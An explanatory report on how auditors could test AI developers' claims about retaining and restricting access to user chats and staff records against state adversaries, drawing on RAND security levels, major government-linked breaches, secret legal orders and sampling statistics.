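# Verifying AI developers' data-retention and access-control claims against state adversaries

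## The data AI developers hold, what they promise about it, and who checks

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold a great deal of data about their users and staff. User data are the prompts that customers type, the files they upload, the answers they get back, their account details and anything the company derives from these. Staff data are records about employees and contractors, such as personnel files, internal messages, login credentials and logs of who opened which system. Developers publish statements about how they treat both kinds of data. A retention claim is a company's statement of what data it keeps, in what form, for how long and with what exceptions. An access-control claim is its statement of who can read given data, under what conditions and how that access is recorded.

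Checking such statements is ordinary audit work when the concern is a careless or dishonest company. It is harder when the concern is a state adversary, meaning a government, or a group working for one, that seeks data it has not openly been given. A state can break into systems, recruit an employee, compromise a supplier or serve a secret legal order. Retention and access then affect security as well as privacy. If the company's claims are true, a conversation destroyed on day 30 cannot be stolen on day 40, and an intruder who takes over an employee's account can at first reach only the data the company says that account can open.

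The developer trains and runs the model and writes the data policy. A cloud host owns the machines that store much of the data. A reseller offers the developer's model through its own service and may keep the records itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft act as both host and reseller. An auditor examines a claim, usually at the developer's expense, and signs a conclusion. A regulator enforces privacy or consumer law and can demand documents that an auditor can only request. The state adversary may work through any of these parties, and the same government can be both regulator and adversary.

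### The path of one message

When someone types a medical question into a chatbot, the text starts on their phone or laptop. It is encrypted on its way to the developer, but a supplier's machine may decrypt it before it arrives. OpenAI's list of sub-processors (outside companies that handle customers' data on its behalf), updated in July 2026, has 19 entries for its business products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The list includes Cloudflare as the content delivery network. When requests are sent to OpenAI's US or European regional addresses, a Cloudflare service decrypts them within the chosen region.

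The message then reaches a model server, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs) that computes the reply. Six companies on OpenAI's list supply cloud infrastructure, among them Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. An ordinary server holds the text in readable form while the model works on it. Afterwards, it may keep the intermediate numbers that the model computed from the prompt, so that it doesn't have to process the same opening text again. OpenAI encrypts this cache, stores it on the GPU machine itself and says it lasts at most 24 hours.

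Other copies last longer. The developer stores the conversation so that the user can come back to it. A separate abuse-monitoring log may hold the prompt, the reply and the output of classifiers, which are programs that score a message for signs of misuse. For most API features, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if that is needed to comply with the law or protect against harm. If a classifier flags the message, people may read it. OpenAI may share samples of flagged API content with outside moderators, who work for TaskUs in the Philippines and for Accenture in the Philippines and North America. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some of them from service providers, read a subset of chats. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them out, but a chat in which the user has typed their name and diagnosis still identifies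 them.

Information from a chat can be stored in other forms, which may remain after the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT can turn a remark into a "memory" that it consults in later conversations. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) cites OpenAI's help pages, which say that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an uploaded file saved to the user's Library stays until the user deletes it there, even if the chat is gone, and backups may hold it for up to 30 days more. If the user allows training, the text may also enter the data used to train the company's next model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained.

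Account details can leak separately from chats. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel, a supplier that ran web analytics for OpenAI, and exported a dataset with names, email addresses and basic browser details. eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* reports that the attacker obtained no chats or passwords. API customers' details could still have been in the dataset even if they had deleted every stored prompt.

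Where the copies are stored also depends on who sold the service. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rules for the company's most capable models. When a customer uses Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon Bedrock, the retained prompts stay in Amazon's cloud, so an auditor who examined only Anthropic's systems would not see them. Anthropic holds the prompts retained from the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS, under its own controls.

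### One employee's record

Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) applies to job applicants as well as employees and contractors in the United States. The company may collect their passport and social security numbers, home address, bank details, background check and interviewers' notes. Later it adds appraisals, and its systems record usernames, passwords, browsing history, uploads, downloads and access logs. OpenAI's notice to staff, dated October 2023, also covers keystroke and print records, building entries, medical reports, grievances and next of kin.

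Recruitment agencies, payroll firms, email and hosting providers, insurers and lawyers may also each receive part of the record. Inside OpenAI, human resources staff, the responsible managers and system administrators can access it on a need-to-know basis, and any colleague may see a person's name, job title and location.

An AI developer's internal records can help a state adversary reach other targets. They can show which engineers can open which systems, who has family in which country, and who is in dispute with a manager. Auditors need access logs to test access-control claims, but those logs can also guide an intruder. In 2023 a hacker breached an OpenAI employee forum and gained access to internal secrets. The company told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, and employees worried that if a private individual could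 get in, a foreign government could too.

### What the developers promise

Retention claims typically promise deletion within a month, with exceptions. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI "schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days", unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. On another help page, OpenAI says simply that it deletes cleared chats within 30 days. Under the first wording, a chat could be scheduled for deletion but still exist. The legal exception matters in practice, and OpenAI repeated it to users when explaining a court order over their data in its litigation with The New York Times.

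The main consumer services differ more in their exceptions than in their headline periods.

| Service | Ordinary chats | What lasts longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | De-identified chats, and chats kept for security or legal obligations; no stated limit |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; safety scores, up to 7 years; feedback, 5 years; de-identified training copies, up to 5 years; chats kept for legal duties, disputes or misuse, no stated limit |
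| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with activity saving off | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years even if the user deletes them; some data kept for security or legal purposes, no stated limit |

Anthropic makes a typical access-control claim for its most capable models: "By default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations". The exception is a small set of approved reviewers, who gain access through a controlled path, for example after a safety system has flagged the content. Every access goes into a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify". OpenAI makes a looser promise for ChatGPT, under which a limited number of authorized staff and service providers may read content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI says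 it logs all such access.

Anthropic's sentence describes what staff are able to do, while OpenAI's describes only what they are permitted to do. An auditor could refute Anthropic's claim by finding one unapproved employee whose account can open the conversations, even if that employee never looked at them. To refute OpenAI's claim, the auditor would have to find that someone had read conversations for a purpose other than the four it lists.

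A developer may also list its exceptions on different pages. For its consumer plans, Anthropic says employees can see conversations in two cases: the user has consented while sending feedback, or designated safety staff need to enforce the usage rules. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that a small number of people involved in model training may see chats from users who allow training, after the company has removed the link to the user's ID. An auditor who took the shorter list as complete would test the wrong claim.

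The promises also change quickly, so audits a few months apart may test different ones. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and outputs after processing a request. Its reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Businesses objected, and the company dropped the requirement within three months, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement: customers can hold the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, and eligible customers get ZDR until the system is ready.

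### From "secure" to a claim that someone can test

An auditor cannot test the claim "your data are secure", because no single observation would contradict it. A break-in may result from weak defences or only from a very strong attacker, and a year with no known break-in may mean that nobody noticed the intruder. Anthropic warns staff in its employment policy that nobody can guarantee any storage system to be "100 percent secure".

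Retention and access-control claims both fit a form that an auditor can use: data D is unreadable by party P after time T, except in cases E. If P holds even one readable copy after T, outside E, the claim is false. In a retention claim, P is everyone and T is the deletion deadline. In an access-control claim, P is everyone outside a named group and T is when the company first stores the data.

In OpenAI's promise about deleted chats, D is the text of the conversation, so the saved file, the memory and the analytics record each need a separate statement. T is 30 days after the user presses delete. The starting event matters because under Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the 30 days for API customers run from when the company receives or generates the text, whether or not anyone asks for deletion. P is less clear. OpenAI promises deletion from "its systems", but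 it also stores content on service providers' systems, so an auditor would have to ask whether the same deadline applies to them.

Claim E is the hardest to test. OpenAI sets no time limit on its security and legal exceptions, so it could say it kept almost any chat for security reasons. The claim becomes testable only if the company also records which chats it kept and under which exception.

Developers usually define P with their own workforce in mind. The access-control claims quoted above cover employees and, in OpenAI's case, service providers, but not an engineer at the cloud host or a foreign intelligence officer using a reviewer's stolen login. A test of such a claim against a state adversary has to include those people in P.

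Willing raised similar questions for companies buying ZDR: whether logs, metadata and safety signals count as retained, whether any human can see content, who controls the keys, and which jurisdictions can reach the infrastructure. The answer to the last question can include several jurisdictions. According to Anthropic's *Do you host your models on EU servers?*, the company stores business customers' data in the United States, may by default route their traffic through Europe, Asia and Australia, and may carry out safety review in other countries where it or its affiliates operate.

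Anthropic keeps employee records "for as long as needed" for its business purposes and legal duties, which sets no time limit T. The company would have to commit to one before an auditor could test whether it deletes those records on time.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

Attestation means different things in accounting and computer engineering. In accounting, it means an independent practitioner's examination of a company's claim. The US standard described in *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* requires the practitioner to obtain reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the subject matter is free from material misstatement when measured against stated criteria. The practitioner then gives an opinion in a written report.

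Accountants call the company's claim an assertion, which the glossary *Definitions of Terms* defines as any declaration about whether the subject matter accords with the criteria. A sentence with D, P, T and E filled in is an assertion. Under *AT Section 101*, a standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, the practitioner should ordinarily obtain the assertion in writing. Without a written assertion, the practitioner may still report but should restrict the report's use.

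In computing, an attestation is a statement signed by a chip about which software it is running. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they expected. The signature covers only the software on one machine, while an accountant can examine people and procedures over a period, for instance whether managers withdrew departing staff's logins on time. From here on, "audit opinion" means the accountant's signed conclusion and "hardware attestation" means the chip's signed statement.

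## How a state can get at the data

The same state can be a weak adversary for one company and a very strong one for another, because it commits its best people to only some targets. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, accounts for this by grading operations instead of countries. It defines five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by how many skilled people an attacker commits, how long they have and how much they can spend. Each has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), a set of protective measures meant to stop attackers of that capacity.

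| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Hacker looking for any easy victim | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months; or one insider with fewer resources but existing access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | SL3 likely stops syndicates or insiders |
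| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these |

OC4 and OC5 also assume resources that a criminal group can't readily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications networks. The evidence is thinnest at these levels. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Many of those working in national security said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

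An OC level describes a single operation, but a state can run many. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If, for illustration, a company's defences had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A state can also operate well below the highest level it can reach. For example, it can recruit an employee, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. RAND places such an insider at OC3.

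### Why a rating for model weights does not cover chats

RAND built the scale for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers. Ten pages of chat take up about 30 kilobytes, so one terabyte would hold more than 30 million chats of that length. A limit on outgoing traffic that would stop a thief from copying the weights would still let one diplomat's conversations through. A thief also needs nearly the whole weights file to run the model, but a single chat or personnel file can be useful alone.

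RAND has since extended the scale to research know-how, which has some of the same properties. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. RAND's SL2 rules out storing weights on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. The researchers doubt that any company could isolate its know-how as completely. User data are even harder to confine, because they begin on the customer's device and the customer expects to be able to open them again.

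Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several routes as feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These routes depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, so they probably threaten chats and personnel files as well. The researchers' main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that no person or system can reach all of it. Chats should be easier to divide than research, because a researcher often has to combine ideas from several projects, while hardly any employee needs to read the chats of more than a few customers. An auditor can therefore ask how many customers' data a single login or key would expose.

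A company may choose different levels for different assets, so a developer that announces SL3 for its weights has made no claim about its chat logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, describe a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

### Intrusion: the stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to investigate major incidents. The board describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

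The group had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's login system used to mark a session as genuine. With the key and a flaw in that system, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. Its security team detected unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, and the next day saw alerts from a rule its staff had built on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, so customers on cheaper plans could not have built the same rule.

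An access-control claim that covered only Microsoft's own staff could have been true throughout the intrusion. Effective access, meaning everyone who could read the data whether or not policy allowed it, also included whoever held the key. A review of mailbox permissions would not have found the intruder, because the forged sessions looked like those of valid users. A review of keys might have found a warning sign, since this key was more than two years overdue for retirement when the group used it. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this.

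Microsoft also left an inaccurate account of the cause uncorrected for months. On 6 September 2023 it published what it believed was the likely explanation. In November it acknowledged to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, but when the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had got the key. An auditor who relied on the post that winter would have been misled, even though no secret order prevented Microsoft from correcting it.

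### Lawful access: Salt Typhoon

US law requires telephone companies to build systems through which the authorities can carry out court-approved wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, breached these systems at several companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The systems held wiretap requests, from which a foreign intelligence service can learn which of its agents the United States is watching.

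The Salt Typhoon campaign began in 2019 and stayed hidden until 2024, according to FBI officials cited in dig.watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data*. Counts of its victims vary because they measure different things. US officials had confirmed nine American telecom companies as victims by December 2024. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the number of compromised companies in the hundreds, including AT&T and Verizon. DiMolfetta's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* reports that the FBI notified at least 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems, which does not prove that it broke into them.

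The harm to individuals varied too. The group took call records in bulk, and dig.watch reports that it stole data from millions of Americans. Fortune (2024), citing a White House briefing, reports that the group accessed the private communications of only "a limited number of individuals".

Some of the telecoms companies could have caught the Salt Typhoon hack sooner. In 2024, T-Mobile searched for suspicious activity for months and found intruders in its network soon enough to avoid a widespread breach. Its security chief and three colleagues removed them by cutting the cable of a compromised machine in a data centre. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government had received a warning about "perilous" weaknesses in the telephone networks years before the hack became known.

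An AI developer needs a tool to find and export a customer's chats when it receives a legal demand, and a tool that lets reviewers open flagged conversations when they investigate abuse. An intruder who takes over either tool can read whatever its authorized users can read, and may also learn whom a government is investigating. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers who broke into Google in 2009 had reached a database with years of information about US surveillance orders. An audit of access controls therefore has to cover the legal team's export tools as well as the engineers' accounts.

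### Staff records: the Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, and in 2015 it also held the files of most people who had applied for a security clearance. In June and July of that year, it disclosed two connected thefts. One exposed the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. The other exposed background investigations on 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million spouses or partners of applicants. The intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

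The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform reconstructed the timing of the breaches at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in a 2016 report. OPM learned of one intruder in March 2014, watched it for two months and expelled it on 27 May. A second intruder had been inside since 7 May. It copied the background investigations that summer and the personnel records in December. OPM did not detect it until 15 April 2015, more than eleven months after it got in. In the summer of 2014, OPM could truthfully have said that it had removed an intruder, even though its records were not safe.

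James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. China denied that its government was responsible.

The clearance form asks about relatives abroad, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment, all of which could help someone who wanted to pressure an employee. OPM's files covered State Department staff but not the CIA's, so an embassy employee with no matching record might well be an intelligence officer. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

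An AI developer's personnel records cover far fewer people but contain some of the same information, such as background checks and details of next of kin. Such data stay useful for a long time because employees can't change their fingerprints or relatives the way a company can change a stolen password. Unless a retention claim includes a deadline for deleting the files of former staff and rejected applicants, those people stay exposed indefinitely, and the company can no longer easily warn or help them.

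### The legal order

A state with legal authority over a company can order it to hand over the data instead of breaking in. RAND's security levels measure how well a company resists theft, not how well it resists such an order. A company with perfect defences would still have to obey a valid order for data it can read.

In the United States, the FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's prior approval. A communications provider that receives one must hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. A letter to an AI developer could therefore show who is behind an account but not what that person typed. The FBI can forbid the company from revealing the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as danger to national security.

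Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the content of communications by targeting foreigners outside the United States, without an individual court order for each one. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year, and the government then directs companies to help. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. In 2024 Congress expanded the definition of a provider to cover many businesses with access to equipment that stores or carries communications, which could include AI developers and their cloud hosts.

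Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but surveillance under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying its order to comply. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, the court had already approved another year of surveillance, to March 2027. A company could therefore still be under a binding directive in December 2026, even though the statute had lapsed. Unless Congress restores the power, the government will generally need a separate order for each target once that approval expires, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

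China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. The law requires the agencies to respect rights and allows people to complain to higher authorities about abuse, but it sets out no procedure for a company to contest a request in court. Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds to the pressure Chinese authorities could already apply. Either way, a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a request and risky to disclose one, so the dispute matters little to an auditor.

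The British order to Apple concerned the design of Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage that keeps the encryption keys on the user's own devices. Apple cannot read data protected this way, even when it receives a lawful demand. The order was a technical capability notice, issued under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group that is challenging the notices, such a notice can require a company to change its services so that the government can use its surveillance powers.

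In February 2025, after The Washington Post reported the notice, Apple withdrew the setting from British users. Apple did not confirm why, and The Record noted that the law would have barred it from citing a notice as the reason. A court filing that summer showed the order would have covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Constantin (2026), *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reported that Britain later narrowed its demand to UK users and that by August 2026 Apple was challenging that version too.

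On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a UK court, publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, ending almost two years of official refusal to confirm or deny it (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. The text of the notice remains secret. The government says that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it already had, that strict safeguards apply, and that officials never have direct access to a company's systems.

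### How much a company's denial is worth

A state may use these powers in secret, and a company under a secret order cannot disclose it. A sceptic could therefore argue that a company's denial carries little weight, as does any audit that relies on it.

The premise about secrecy holds for all three countries, though secrecy is not automatic everywhere. The FBI has to certify a reason before it can bar the recipient of a national security letter from disclosing it. Under Section 702, even the court's general approval can stay secret. Two senior US senators asked the government to publish the March 2026 approval within 15 days, but according to the Congressional Research Service it had apparently not been published by 22 June. In Britain, the information regulator's decision in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) upheld the government's refusal to tell outsiders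 whether it held any information about the Apple notice. The decision came in February, a year after the press had described the notice.

The premise about disclosure is also largely right, and it applies to auditors. The recipient of a national security letter may tell its lawyer and the people it needs in order to comply, but it needs the FBI's permission to tell anyone else, including an auditor. Computer Weekly reported that the British tribunal said it had no power to let anyone discuss the Apple notice with the US Congress. Apple could therefore hardly have disclosed the notice to an auditor.

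US gag orders forbid disclosure, but it is doubtful that a US court could force a company to publish a false denial. If a company can decline to comment but instead states flatly that it has never received a directive for its users' chats, the statement is some evidence that it has not, because executives who lied would take a legal risk they could have avoided by staying silent. A vaguer denial is weaker evidence. In June 2013, after leaked documents named them as sources for a US surveillance programme, several technology companies denied giving the government "direct access" to their servers. The programme worked by serving directives on companies, so a company could obey every directive and still truthfully deny giving direct access.

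A company official who denies that a state has access to user data may not know about the access. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had searched its customers' incoming email for the US government the year before. According to the report, Yahoo's security team had not been told about the search program and at first thought it was the work of hackers. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report is accurate, Yahoo's head of security could have honestly but wrongly assured an auditor, before the team found the program, that no such search was taking place.

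The conclusion therefore applies only to the part of an audit that depends on what managers say. An auditor can also examine which keys exist, who can use them and whether expired data are still readable, and a gag order does not directly change that evidence. A secret system for handing over data would still be software running somewhere, with an account that could read the chats. The company could keep that system out of the audit's scope, so whether the auditor found it would depend on how freely they could choose where to look.

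### Transparency reports, warrant canaries, courts and encryption

Many companies publish transparency reports, which count the demands they receive from governments. These can be informative about ordinary police requests, but US law allows companies to report national security orders only in ranges. A company that reports each type of order separately can use bands of 500, starting at 0–499, so a reader can't tell whether it received one order or 400. It may use narrower bands, starting at 0–99, if it reports once a year and combines all types of national security demand. Twitter sued to publish exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023.

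The delay matters more for AI developers. A company must wait about six months before counting a FISA order in its report, or 540 days if the order is the first it has received for a product. An AI developer that received its first such order for a new chatbot in December 2026 could not include it in these figures until the middle of 2028, and the product and its retention terms may have changed several times by then.

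A company that has never received a secret order is not bound by a gag order, so it can say that it has received none. A warrant canary is a statement of this kind that the company repeats periodically and removes when it stops being true. In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter or a FISA order. It omitted the statement from its report for 2015, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers reasonably took the omission as a sign that Reddit had received such an order, but they could not learn which agency had asked, what data it wanted or how many people the data concerned.

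A canary also works only once. After the first order, the company can't honestly restore the statement, so later and larger orders cause no visible change. Companies sometimes drop such statements for unrelated reasons, such as when new lawyers advise caution. US courts have not settled whether a government could make a company leave a false one up. A specific canary that an accountable executive renews on schedule has some value to an auditor while it lasts. If it is missing, the auditor has reason to ask questions but can't conclude from that alone that there was an order.

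Court challenges sometimes force a government to admit what it did, but they are slow. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004 and could not speak freely about it until 2015. Yahoo fought a directive under the law that preceded Section 702 and lost in 2008, but the public did not learn that Yahoo was the challenger until 2013.

Apple's case went faster, though for a reason that may not help other companies. The British government at first wanted to hide even the existence of a claim, but the tribunal refused, as the judges Singh and Johnson recorded in April 2025. Because the government would not confirm the notice, the tribunal then planned to hear legal arguments on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*. The tribunal eventually confirmed the notice,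 reasoning that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, as quoted in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Press leaks and remarks by US politicians, including the president, had made secrecy pointless. An order that nobody had leaked would not meet that test, and the tribunal noted that a government can also settle or withdraw a case to avoid confirming anything.

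Encryption that shuts out the company is the most powerful of these answers because it does not depend on what anyone is allowed to say. If only the user's devices hold the keys, a company ordered to hand over stored data can supply only text it cannot read, and an auditor can check the design without asking about orders. However, a state can order the company to change the design. That is more conspicuous than a demand for one person's files. When Apple withdrew its setting in Britain, customers could see that something had happened even though Apple could not explain it. A change slipped into a software update might be much harder to see, so the auditor would have to check each version as it was released.

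AI services can only partly use this protection. An ordinary model server works on readable text, so user-held keys can protect stored conversations but not live requests. Designs based on protected hardware try to protect live requests too. If a business customer holds the keys to its own stored chats, as Anthropic plans for some monitoring data, a state has to serve its order on the customer, who at least learns of it.

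Deletion similarly limits what an order can reach. A company cannot produce a chat it has destroyed on schedule, but an order can cover future messages, and a court can require a company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted.

### The same claim against two states

Suppose a US developer with no staff, servers or business in China promises that only a small review team can read stored chats. China's intelligence agencies would have little legal power over the developer, so the promise's reliability against them would depend on the company's defences against OC4 and OC5 operations. Those defences would not keep chats from the US government, which can issue a directive requiring the company to produce any chat the review team could open.

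For a Chinese developer, the positions are reversed. DeepSeek's 2025 privacy policy placed users' data on servers in China, so Chinese agencies could ask the company for the data, while US agencies would probably have to steal it. A German official who used either service would face a foreign state with legal power over the provider. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker in its analysis of theft, but it expects companies to have a significantly harder time preventing theft where the local intelligence services have a history of running cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

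The same state can have different powers over different users' data. Section 702 lets US agencies target a French user in Lyon without an individual court order, but not an American in Ohio. A US developer's claim that the government needs a court order for the particular person to obtain their chats could therefore be true for the American but not for the French user.

A state's legal power can extend well beyond its own companies. Britain is not Apple's home state, yet its first order to Apple would have covered customers worldwide. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), people outside the UK could still turn on the stronger encryption on 21 November 2026. So the claim "Apple cannot read your iCloud backup" could be true for a customer in Paris who had turned it on and false for one in London. Because Apple can read the London customer's backup, either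 a US or a British order could reach it.

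## How much a test result proves

A single iCloud backup that Apple can read would disprove the claim that Apple can't read its customers' backups. A thousand backups that Apple can't read would make the claim more likely but wouldn't prove it, because the next one might be readable. One counterexample likewise disproves any claim that nobody outside a named group can read some data, but an auditor can't prove such a claim with any number of tests that turn up no violation.

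Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states the general rule that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't show that the password is safe, since a thief may guess it tomorrow. They also don't refute the claim that a thief will guess it eventually, because that claim has no deadline.

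Retention claims are easier to test because they have a deadline. An auditor could confirm that "no readable copy of this chat exists on day 31" by searching every place a copy could be on that day, although in practice nobody is likely to have a complete list of those places. An access-control claim applies for as long as the company holds the data, so even a complete search today would not show that the claim will be true tomorrow.

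Herley's argument depends on people recognising a bad outcome when it happens, as the owner of an emptied bank account does. But someone whose chats a foreign intelligence service has copied still has the chats and may notice nothing. Auditors who wait for evidence of a theft may never get it, so they do better to look for anyone who could read the data, whether or not they have.

Even a mathematical proof holds only under its assumptions. Researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, lets information flow through storage only where its security policy permits. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, reports that Spectre violated this property five years later. Spectre is a flaw in processors, and the proof concerned only the software running on them.

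### What a random sample can show

Suppose an auditor picks n deleted chats at random, searches for each one after the deadline and finds none. If a share p of all deleted chats had survived, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%.

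With 300 clean samples, the bound is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. It works well for samples larger than about 30. Even with a bound of 1%, if users delete ten million chats a month, 100,000 of them could remain stored.

The formula assumes the search would find any copy that existed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the auditor's search finds only half of the surviving copies, 300 clean samples give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. The bound also applies only to the records the auditor sampled from, so 300 clean results from the live database give no information about the backups.

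The same reasoning gives the chance that a sample contains at least one affected record, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of records affected | Chance that 300 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 40 in 100 million | 0.01% | About 7.5 million |

In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues used this calculation to test the opposite promise, that a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, a check of 460 random blocks has a better than 99% chance of finding damage. For a given share of damage, the number of blocks to check hardly depends on the file's size, so sampling takes little work even for a very large archive.

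This method is well suited to detecting careless storage. A failed deletion program or a forgotten backup tends to leave thousands of records behind, regardless of whose they are, so a few hundred random checks in the right place have a good chance of finding one.

### When a state chooses its targets

An intelligence agency usually targets particular people. Suppose it is reading the chats of 40 diplomats and dissidents on an AI service with 100 million accounts. An auditor who checks 300 random accounts has about one chance in 8,000 of including any of the 40, as the last row of the table implies. Even then, the auditor can detect the intrusion only if the account shows some trace of it.

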